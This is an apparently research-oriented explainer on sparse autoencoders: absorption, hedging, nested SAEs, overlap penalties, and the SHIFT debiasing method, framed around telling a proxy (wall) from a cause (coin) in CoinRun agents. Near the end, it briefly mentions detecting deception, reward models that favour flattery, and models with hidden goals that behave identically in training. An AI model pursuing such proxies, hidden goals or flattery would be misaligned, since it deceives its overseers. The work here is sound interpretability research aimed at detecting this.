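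These methods have worked less well on language models. Tied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B still showed something like absorption, and the researchers struggled to make the extra penalty work there. They suspect that strong and weak activations overlap too much in real SAEs.

### Looser rules for the encoder

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) propose a softer form of tying, in which a latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ but their inner product must be 1. This reduced the share of dead latents from about 20% to almost none in small ReLU SAEs, and separate training runs produced more similar latents.

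*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) adds a penalty on the general latents in a two-level SAE. The penalty pushes each latent's encoder direction to be perpendicular to the decoder directions of the others.

Neither rule excludes absorption. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, when absorption is full, the cause latent has encoder direction c − p and decoder direction c, while the proxy latent has encoder direction p and decoder direction c + p. The table shows whether these directions satisfy each rule.

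| Rule | One latent per feature | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent has the same encoder and decoder direction | met | broken (cosine similarity 0.71) |
| Each latent's encoder and decoder have inner product 1 | met | met |
| Each encoder is perpendicular to the other latent's decoder | met | met |
| The decoder directions are perpendicular | met | broken (cosine similarity 0.71) |

The two middle rules together require only that the encoder undo the decoder, and an absorbed pair does this perfectly.

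Encoder and decoder directions can also be similar without a rule that requires it. *HiPACE* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.94 between the encoder and decoder directions of the latents that fired most for each of 50 families of nouns in Pythia-160M. This is better evidence against full absorption than against hedging, because hedging adds the same feature to both directions and so leaves them similar. *HiPACE*, however, presents the similarity as a sign that the latents are free of hedging.

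### Nested SAEs

A nested SAE, also called a Matryoshka SAE after the Russian dolls, arranges its latents in levels. It reconstructs each activation several times, first with a small set of latents and then with larger sets that include the earlier ones. The loss adds up the results:

loss = sum over levels m of (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ)

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and Sₘ is their sparsity penalty. TopK versions leave out Sₘ. Common, general features tend to end up in the inner levels, where they reduce the error at every level.

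Training the inner level to reconstruct the input on its own discourages absorption. Suppose the inner level has a latent for the coin but none for the wall. If the coin latent is inactive whenever a wall is present, the inner reconstruction leaves out the coin on those inputs. The resulting error offsets the benefit of activating fewer latents.

But the inner level is in effect a narrow SAE, so it hedges. If 95% of coins lie beside a wall and no wall appears without a coin, the earlier formula for a single latent gives a coin latent that contains 0.97 times as much wall as coin. The outer levels discourage this mixing because they have a separate latent for the wall. *Broken Latents* suggests that hedging should be less severe if the parent occurs much more often alone than with any particular child. With a reliable proxy, the parent instead occurs much more often with the child than alone.

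Chanin and colleagues tried to make absorption and hedging cancel out. Absorption adds a negative component of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder, while hedging adds a positive one, so they multiplied the inner level's loss by a weight β to balance the two. In their toy model, the parent feature appeared in 25% of inputs, and each of its three children appeared in 15% of those inputs. The nested SAE had four latents, one of them in the inner level.

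- With β = 0, the inner loss had no effect, and the SAE showed absorption.
- When only the inner loss shaped the parent latent, it showed hedging.
- With β = 0.25, the SAE represented all four features almost perfectly.

Training started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows which solutions are stable but not whether training would reach them from a random start.

One weight can't balance every pair of features. When the children occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences, the best value Chanin and colleagues found was 0.17. Even at that weight, the parent latent hedged slightly with the most common child and showed slight absorption with the rarest. A proxy that accompanies its cause 95% of the time would need a different weight from most other features. The researchers suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

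They also trained nested SAEs with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, on Gemma 2 2B. They gave each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the innermost level had about a third of the outermost level's weight. This worked better than equal weights on several measures, including how well single latents detected known concepts, and the absorption score remained good.

### Penalising overlap

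A more direct approach is to penalise similar decoder directions. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds the squared overlaps between decoder directions to the loss of a TopK SAE. Levinson describes a related method, OrtSAE, which penalises high cosine similarity between pairs of directions.

In an SAE with an L1 penalty, this can counteract absorption. If the proxy latent leans towards the cause by δ, its squared cosine similarity with the cause latent is δ²/(1 + δ²). This is also the squared error that the latent leaves when the proxy appears alone. An overlap penalty with weight μ therefore acts roughly as if a share μ of the inputs contained lone proxies, and the earlier formula for the tilt becomes

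δ ≈ λq/(λq + 2b + 2μ)

where q is the frequency of inputs with both features and b is the frequency of real lone proxies. With λ = 0.1, no lone proxies and μ equal to q, the tilt falls from 1 to about 0.05.

The penalty reduces the tilt without any examples of the proxy alone because it is based on the assumption that the correct directions are perpendicular. The model's own directions for the cause and the proxy may overlap when the two are related. If they do, the penalty pushes the latents away from those directions.

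Perpendicular latents can also be mixed. In *Broken Latents*, the mixed latents for features 5 and 7 were already perpendicular, so an overlap penalty would not have helped. If each contains an amount a of feature 12 and −b of the other's main feature, their overlap is a² − 2b, which is zero when b = a²/2.

Nelson and colleagues penalise overlap only among the latents that respond most strongly to the same input. This penalty might not apply to an absorbed pair, because each latent's score is about zero when the other fires.

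*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds orthogonality into the encoding instead. Its Matching Pursuit SAE selects the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the latent just selected. This allows related latents to have overlapping directions, but it doesn't discourage latents that combine features. If the activation is c + p and the SAE has latents for c, p and (c + p)/√2, it selects the merged latent first, because that latent's inner product with the activation is √2, compared with 1 for each of the others. Nothing then remains for the other two to encode.

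### Training with a second SAE

Levinson's method targets combinations such as the Einstein latent by training a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE. The main SAE pays a penalty for each decoder direction dᵢ that the meta-SAE rebuilds easily:

penalty = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖²/σ²)

Here d̂ᵢ is the rebuilt direction and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. The penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and close to 0 for a very poor one. Training alternates between ten steps on the main SAE and five on the meta-SAE, so the meta-SAE keeps adapting to the new directions.

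The main experiment used GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents in the main SAE and 1,800 in the meta-SAE. Levinson tried nine settings and selected the one that most reduced how often latents fired together.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength of correlation between latents' firing | 0.00227 | 7.5% lower |
| Reconstruction error | 0.097 | 9.3% higher |
| Increase in GPT-2's loss when using the reconstruction | 2.5% | 3.1% |
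| Interpretability score (−1 to 1) | 0.230 | 0.248 |

The interpretability score measures how well a description of a latent helps a language model tell real examples from altered ones. Only 51.6% of the latents scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE, so the typical latent barely improved. A stronger penalty made latents fire together more.

Lower correlation between latents is also ambiguous, because absorption can cause it. In the four-feature toy model, correct latents for the parent and child would have a correlation of 0.40. Under full absorption they never fire together, and the correlation is −0.11. The measure ignores the sign of the correlation, so absorption improves the result.

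The individual examples are more convincing. The ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", while the jointly trained SAE had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". On Gemma 2 9B, joint training separated edible cookies from web cookies. The interpretability score for that model rose by 8.6%, but the SAEs had not finished training and the correlation results were mixed.

These examples separate different meanings of a word rather than two properties that occur together. The penalty may also do little against absorption in language models. In the "short" latent from Gemma 2 2B, the "starts with S" direction accounted for only about 1.4% of the decoder direction's squared length, so removing it would hardly change how easily a meta-SAE could rebuild the rest.

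### Choosing how many latents can be active

Some mixing can be fixed by choosing a better L0, without a new type of SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the L0 that minimizes the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. If L0 is wrong, many latents contain parts of the same features, so their directions should overlap more. In the toy model with 50 features, this measure was lowest at the correct L0 of 11.

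The researchers then trained Batch TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The latents also detected known concepts best when L0 was near 200. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity was almost constant over a wide range of higher L0 values, so the measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using it with other tests.

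A single L0 may not suit every latent. Some latents in Gemma appeared purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others appeared more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent, did better at high L0 than Batch TopK SAEs.

The average is also of little use for judging any particular proxy. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs of latents, so one absorbed pair has no visible effect on the average. A better L0 does not provide a latent for a feature that has none.

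### How the methods compare

SAEBench's test of spurious correlation removal is the benchmark closest to the problem of proxies. Researchers train a classifier to predict an attribute such as a person's profession, using data in which profession and gender always go together. They then ablate the latents that seem to represent gender and measure whether the classifier improves on balanced data.

The results don't consistently favour one remedy. Brzozowski and Chung found that aligned training improved the score at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma 2 2B it helped only above an L0 of about 110. In Nelson and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M, an ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.381, a version that allowed negative activations scored 0.330, and adding their overlap penalty to that version raised its score only to 0.348. For nested SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found that giving the inner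 levels more weight improved this score, but less weight worked better on a similar test. They could not explain the difference. *SynthSAEBench* warns that these scores vary a lot between runs.

This test is easier than one with a perfect proxy. Profession and gender go together in the classifier's data, but the SAEs train on general text, where the two often occur separately.

Synthetic data let researchers compare an SAE's features directly with the true ones. The nested SAEs that did best in *SynthSAEBench* detected features with an F1 score of about 0.88. Supervised probes, which are trained on the correct labels, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect these features, but no SAE fully separated them.

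The benchmark's design may have helped the nested SAEs. About two thirds of its features belong to hierarchies. The 128 features at the top of these hierarchies are also the most common, and the innermost level of the nested SAEs had exactly 128 latents.

Nested SAEs did much worse in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues. They were one of three types that recovered fewer than a tenth of the features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three types recovered almost none. This shows that an advantage on one set of synthetic data may disappear on another. But the features were independent, so a design meant for hierarchies couldn't help, and the result doesn't show how well any of the SAEs would separate a cause from its proxy. Neither comparison covered tied SAEs, overlap penalties or Levinson's joint training.

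Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on language models with decoder directions held close to random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's output, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. If nearly random directions score this well, a slightly higher score is weak evidence that a new method has found the model's features.

### What no training loss can recover

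None of these methods can separate the cause from the proxy if the two always appear together at a fixed ratio in the SAE's training data. If their strengths are equal, a single merged latent along (c + p)/√2 reconstructs the data perfectly, and there is no other latent for it to overlap with and no separate parts for a meta-SAE to find.

Suppose a designer added a penalty that forced the SAE to use two perpendicular latents anyway. Let w be any vector of length 1/√2 that is perpendicular to c + p, and define

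u = (c + p)/2 + w
v = (c + p)/2 − w

The vectors u and v are perpendicular, have length 1, and sum to c + p. Choosing w = (c − p)/2 gives the true directions c and p. But activations in GPT-2 large have 1,280 dimensions, so there are infinitely many other choices of w. Each gives the same reconstruction error, L0, L1 and overlap, so nothing in these activations favours the true pair.

A different penalty could favour one of these pairs, but only because of an assumption its designer made. The assumption might be correct, but the SAE's training data could not confirm it. The two latents would also fire on exactly the same training inputs, so those inputs would give a researcher no basis for labelling one "coin" and the other "wall".

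## Evidence that tells the proxy from the cause

If the coin and the wall always appear together in an SAE's training data, researchers need other evidence to tell them apart. They can run the model on inputs that contain only one of the two, compare pairs of inputs that differ in a single property, or use an SAE trained on broader data in which one sometimes appears without the other.

### Inputs that differ in one property

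In the three-model example, an input with the cause alone was enough to tell models A and B apart. A matched pair of inputs also reveals the direction of the cause. Suppose two CoinRun levels are identical except that one has no coin. Their activations are c + p + z and p + z, where z stands for all the other features, and subtracting the second from the first leaves exactly c. Without pairs, researchers would have to subtract the average activation on levels without coins from the average on levels with coins, and any other difference between the two groups would end up in the estimate of c.

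*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" to study how language models choose between "is" and "are". In a method called patching, the researchers ran the model on the first input, replaced one latent's activation with its value on the second, and measured how much the model's preference between the verbs changed.

Patching a merged latent doesn't distinguish the proxy from the cause, even with a perfect pair of inputs. The table shows the results for the three models when the first input has a coin and a wall and the second has only the wall. The merged latent has encoder direction (c + p)/√2, as before.

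| Patched from the input without a coin | Model A (cause) | Model B (proxy) | Model C (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged latent | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| SAE error term | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Whole activation | −2 | 0 | −1 |

Removing the coin lowers the latent's activation from √2 to 1/√2, so patching the latent removes half of the coin and half of the wall. Patching the whole activation removes only the coin, and the three models then give different results. Marks and colleagues patch error terms as well as latents. On a pair like this, a large effect from the error term would be a reason to suspect a merged latent.

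Pairs that change several properties at once are less useful. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) considers a method that recovers the right set of concepts but mixes them linearly, so each steering direction may change all of them. To separate the concepts, researchers need pairs for each one in which only that concept varies. With the coin and the wall, they need some pairs that differ only in the coin and others that differ only in the wall.

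### How SHIFT works

Sometimes researchers have no examples that separate the proxy from the cause in the task they care about. SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) is a method for such cases. Marks and colleagues tested it on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, which came from Bias in Bios, a dataset labeled for profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

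The researchers trained two linear classifiers, one for Pythia-70M and one for Gemma 2 2B, on a single layer's activations averaged over each whole biography. SHIFT then has four steps.

1. Use gradients to estimate how much each SAE latent contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies, and keep the latents with the largest effects.
2. Have a person inspect each of these latents and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
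3. Ablate the irrelevant ones.
4. If necessary, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased biographies with those latents still switched off.

The first step left 67 latents for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents irrelevant and ablated them. One of the ablated latents fired on words about women in biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. The researchers kept another latent that fired on "nurse" and "RN".

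The table gives the accuracy in predicting profession on the test set. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Classifier | Pythia, overall | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, overall | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
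| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Marks and colleagues also measured how often each classifier's answer matched the person's gender. From this we can work out how often the classifier followed profession when gender and profession pointed to different answers. If it follows profession in a share s of these conflicts, its accuracy for profession minus its accuracy for gender is s − 1/2. Before SHIFT, the Pythia classifier was 61.9% accurate for profession and 87.4% for gender, so it followed profession in about 25% of conflicts. After SHIFT with retraining, it did so in 91%. For Gemma, the share rose from 36% to 93%.

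A simpler method also did fairly well. It described each biography only by its similarity to 20 words related to the two jobs, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and reached 83.3% with Pythia and 90.2% with Gemma. Unlike SHIFT, it requires someone to list the relevant concepts in advance.

### Where the missing information came from

SHIFT works without biographies that separate gender from profession because the SAEs were trained on other text. Marks and colleagues trained the Pythia SAEs on about 2 billion tokens from the Pile, and the Gemma SAEs, from Gemma Scope, were also trained on general text. Such text mentions female professors and male nurses, and it uses many pronouns in passages unrelated to either job. Gender and profession were inseparable only in the data for the final classifier.

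The people who judged the latents also added information. They looked at passages that activated each latent, drawn from a large collection of text, and they knew that gender was not supposed to decide the answer. SHIFT fits well with Joshi and colleagues' argument that methods without labels still need supervision but move it elsewhere, for example into the choice of data and the interpretation of the results.

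A small calculation shows why ablation can remove the proxy and keep the cause only if they have separate latents. Let c be the direction for profession and p the direction for gender, and suppose gender is g times as strong. After subtracting the average, professors in the training set have the activation c + gp and nurses have −(c + gp). Gradient descent from zero gives the classifier weights proportional to c + gp. A male nurse has the activation −c + gp, so his score is proportional to g² − 1, and the classifier calls him a professor if g is greater than 1. If researchers ablate a pure gender latent and retrain, the training activations become c and −c, and the classifier can only learn profession. If the SAE had a single merged latent, ablating it would reduce every training activation to zero, and the classifier would have nothing to learn from.

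The high accuracy after retraining therefore shows that plenty of information about profession survived the ablation, but not that the ablated latents contained none of it. Before retraining, SHIFT lowered Gemma's accuracy on male professors and female nurses from nearly 100% to about 78%, by the same arithmetic as above. Some of the ablated latents may have contained part of the profession signal, or the ablation may have shifted the scores relative to the classifier's threshold.

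### Deleting the words

A later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argues that this test was too easy. Its main experiment removed pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and trained an ordinary classifier on the remaining text. Using activations from layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the classifier reached 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. Using layer 4, as Marks and colleagues had, it reached only 86.5%.

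The post also examined which of SHIFT's 55 latents for Pythia mattered. Ten of them belonged to the SAE for the embedding layer, where each activation represents a single token without its context.

| Ablated latents | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The 10 in the embedding layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |

Ablating the ten embedding latents is close to deleting words, and it worked better than ablating the other 45.

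This also makes the experiment weaker evidence about merging than it appears. In the embedding layer, "she" and "nurse" never appear in the same activation, even when a biography contains both, so an SAE could learn separate latents for them from the biased biographies alone. The activation for "nurse" might also represent the person's gender, but only in later layers, where the model has moved information between tokens. The coin and the wall are harder to separate because both can be present in the same activation.

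In a reply, Marks agreed that word deletion matches SHIFT on this task and distinguished two things the experiment could have shown. The first is that SHIFT works as intended. If the ablations had removed too little information about gender, the classifier would have learned to use it again, but it didn't. The second is that SHIFT outperforms simpler methods, which the post had refuted.

Marks was not convinced that SHIFT would work on harder tasks where word deletion might fail. If SHIFT succeeded only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, it could fail in the same cases. Marks saw very weak evidence that it would work more generally, such as the results without embedding latents, and thought that only tests on other tasks could settle the question. SHIFT does have a clear advantage over word deletion in that it can reveal a proxy nobody had noticed, while a researcher has to know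 about a proxy before deleting the words for it.

The post suggests several harder tests. Researchers could use SHIFT to improve a classifier that detects deception, or to make a reward model (which scores another model's answers during training) give flattery lower scores. They could also try to distinguish two models that behave identically in training but have different goals. This last test is the closest to CoinRun, and deleting words would help little with it.

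### Spurious correlation removal

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs, which later became part of SAEBench. It is called spurious correlation removal, and its score is

score = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

Here A_biased is the accuracy of the biased classifier on balanced data, A_ablated is its accuracy after the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended property. The score is 0 if the ablation didn't change accuracy and 1 if it raised accuracy to A_oracle. Without retraining, SHIFT's accuracies would give scores of 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma.

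The test doesn't need a person to judge the latents. In the simplest version, researchers train a second classifier to predict the proxy, then ablate the latents that contribute most to that classifier. This requires labels for the proxy, so the score shows whether an SAE has separate latents for a known proxy, not whether someone could have discovered the proxy by reading descriptions of latents.

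SHIFT had needed SAEs at many places in Pythia-70M, but Karvonen and colleagues found that a single TopK SAE on layer 4 could raise profession accuracy from 59% to 90%. This shows that SHIFT doesn't depend on the embedding layer, although a latent in layer 4 may still respond mainly to individual words.

The classifiers for Gemma 2 2B relied mostly on profession rather than gender, so the researchers reversed the test by ablating latents for profession and measuring whether the classifier got better at predicting gender. With the best SAE, accuracy at predicting gender rose from 64% to 83% for professors and nurses, and from 69% to 94% for architects and journalists. Marks and colleagues had avoided this reliance on profession by choosing the layer of Gemma where the original classifier generalised worst.

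SAEBench uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, where the proxy is whether the review is positive. Researchers usually ablate 20 latents. On Gemma 2 2B, nested SAEs had the highest scores at the usual sparsity levels, and they generally improved with width while most other types got worse. This pattern largely remained when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of ablated latents to check whether wider SAEs did worse only because 20 latents are a smaller share of their total. They suspect that feature splitting or absorption explains the decline. On Pythia-160M, nested SAEs had no such advantage.

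The advantage that Brzozowski and Chung found for aligned training on Gemma 2 2B kept growing as L0 rose.

A low score doesn't prove that latents are merged. If an SAE spreads gender over 200 pure latents, ablating 20 of them will leave most of the signal in place. A high score is more informative, since ablating latents that mixed gender and profession equally would have damaged both signals.

### Two ways to choose latents

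The results of an ablation also depend on how researchers choose the latents. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) compared two selection methods on Gemma 2 9B. Attribution selects latents by their estimated effect on the model's answer, and correlation selects latents whose activation correlates with a demographic group.

The researchers asked the model to assign a gender or race to first names and to professions. They treated the names as a test of legitimate knowledge and the professions as a test of stereotypes. For each task and each selection method, they ablated the top 100 latents in every layer. They measured bias by how far the model's answers for a profession were from an even split:

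KL = Σ P(group) · log(P(group) / R(group))

P is the share of answers that name a given group, and R is that group's share in an even split. KL is log 2 (about 0.69) if the model always answers "female" for nurses, and 0 if it does so half the time. A model that answered at random would also score 0, so the test with names is an essential control.

| Source of latents | Selection | Change in bias | Change in accuracy on names |
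|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of names | attribution | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race of names | attribution | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Race of professions | correlation | little improvement | −14.5% |

Attribution therefore reduced bias with little damage to the model's knowledge of names. But it failed badly on a task where the model had to state the level of education each profession requires. The reference for this task was official US employment data instead of an even split. Attribution increased the distance from that data by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost every profession. Correlation reduced the distance by 30.7%.

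Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and legitimate recognition depend on separate mechanisms, but the evidence is mixed. Gender bias fell only slightly overall and barely changed for most professions. Racial bias fell more, but unevenly. It dropped substantially for engineers and developers and rose slightly for janitors and carpenters. Shan and Mueller describe racial bias as deeply entangled with the recognition of race.

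The latents with the highest attribution scores mostly fired on formal language, technical terms and academic phrasing, not on words about gender or race. Shan and Mueller interpret them as proxies for stereotypes about competence. These latents are a problem for SHIFT because a person judging them for a classifier of professions might well keep them. Academic language does seem relevant to whether someone is a professor.

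Because neither selection method examines the contents of a latent, a merged latent that contains both gender and profession could rank highly on both lists, and a researcher would still not know which part affected the answer. In this study, the evidence separating the two came from the tasks, because recognising a name requires knowledge of demographic groups and assigning a gender to a profession does not.

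### An SAE trained only on confounded data

If the explanation of SHIFT is right, the method should work less well with an SAE trained only on male professors and female nurses. Apparently, no one has published an experiment that trains one SAE on confounded data and another on broad data, then compares how well they separate the cause from the proxy in a language model. In the toy models of absorption, researchers varied how often two features occurred together and saw the latents merge, but they had built those features themselves.

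Some evidence shows that training data affect an SAE's latents. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared SAEs for Pythia-70M trained on different collections of text and found both similarities and differences. In one comparison, the SAEs also differed in token count and k, with 100 million tokens and k = 32 for one and 8.2 billion tokens and k = 16 for the other. Another comparison, using 100 million tokens from each of two collections of web text, gave similar results.

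SAEs can also differ greatly by chance alone. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. TopK SAEs varied more than those with an L1 penalty. Comparing one confounded SAE with one broad SAE would therefore prove little.

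A better experiment would keep the language model fixed and train several SAEs, with different random seeds, on each of these datasets:

- biographies of male professors and female nurses only;
- the same number of biographies with all four combinations of gender and profession;
- the same amount of general text;
- mostly confounded biographies, with 1%, 5% or 20% exceptions.

Comparing the first two datasets would isolate the effect of confounding, because they are equally narrow. Comparing the second with the third would show whether narrow data cause problems of their own. The last dataset would test how many exceptions an SAE needs. All the SAEs should have the same width and L0. They should encode either a late layer or averages over whole biographies, so that gender and profession can occur in the same activation.

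Researchers could then estimate the gender and profession directions from balanced biographies and measure how much the latents contribute to each. They could also ablate the gender latents, retrain the classifier on biased biographies, and test it on female professors and male nurses. If the explanation of SHIFT is right, SAEs trained on confounded biographies should do worse on this test than SAEs trained on balanced ones, by more than the variation between seeds.

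*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that SAEs can perform well on functional measures with far less data than researchers normally use, but need more to learn the same latents in every run. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, SAEs reached 85% of their final score for spurious correlation removal after only 20 million tokens. An experiment with little training data might therefore be enough to compare scores but not individual latents.

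The result isn't certain. Even among female nurses, some biographies contain more pronouns than others, and some contain more about nursing. If these amounts vary independently, an SAE could learn separate directions even when no biography breaks the link between gender and profession, as in the earlier example where the strengths of c and p varied. A version with CoinRun would be easier to control. Researchers could take one trained agent and train some SAEs on ordinary levels and others on levels with randomly placed coins.

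### What to do about a suspicious latent

Suppose an analyst has found a latent labelled "coin" and suspects that its decoder vector also includes the direction for the wall. The following steps start with the easiest check.

1. **Count how often each property occurs without the other in the SAE's training data.** If the wall almost never appears without the coin, or the coin without the wall, merging is likely. The count can't establish that it happened.
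2. **Run the whole model on inputs with only the coin and inputs with only the wall.** This shows which property the model's behaviour follows on those inputs, and it doesn't depend on the SAE. Using both kinds matters because a model might respond to either property or require both.
3. **Encode the same inputs with the SAE.** If the reconstruction error rises sharply in both cases, the SAE has probably merged the two. If the activations for the coin and the wall point in the same direction, the model itself has merged them, and a different SAE won't help.
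4. **Estimate c and p from matched pairs and compare them with the latent's decoder direction.** This can establish that the latent writes both properties. It can't establish that the model uses both.
5. **On ordinary inputs, remove c and p from the activation one at a time.** The change in output shows how much the later layers rely on each direction. This is similar to the projection test on the word "short", and it is only as good as the estimates of c and p.
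6. **Train a new SAE on data in which the two come apart, with several seeds.** If it has separate latents for the coin and the wall, the analyst can use them to study other inputs. The analyst should still check that no third latent takes over when both are present.

Steps 2 to 5 need inputs in which the coin and the wall are separate. An analyst who can't find or create such inputs should label the latent "coin or wall" and should not use results from ablating it as evidence that the agent pursues the coin.
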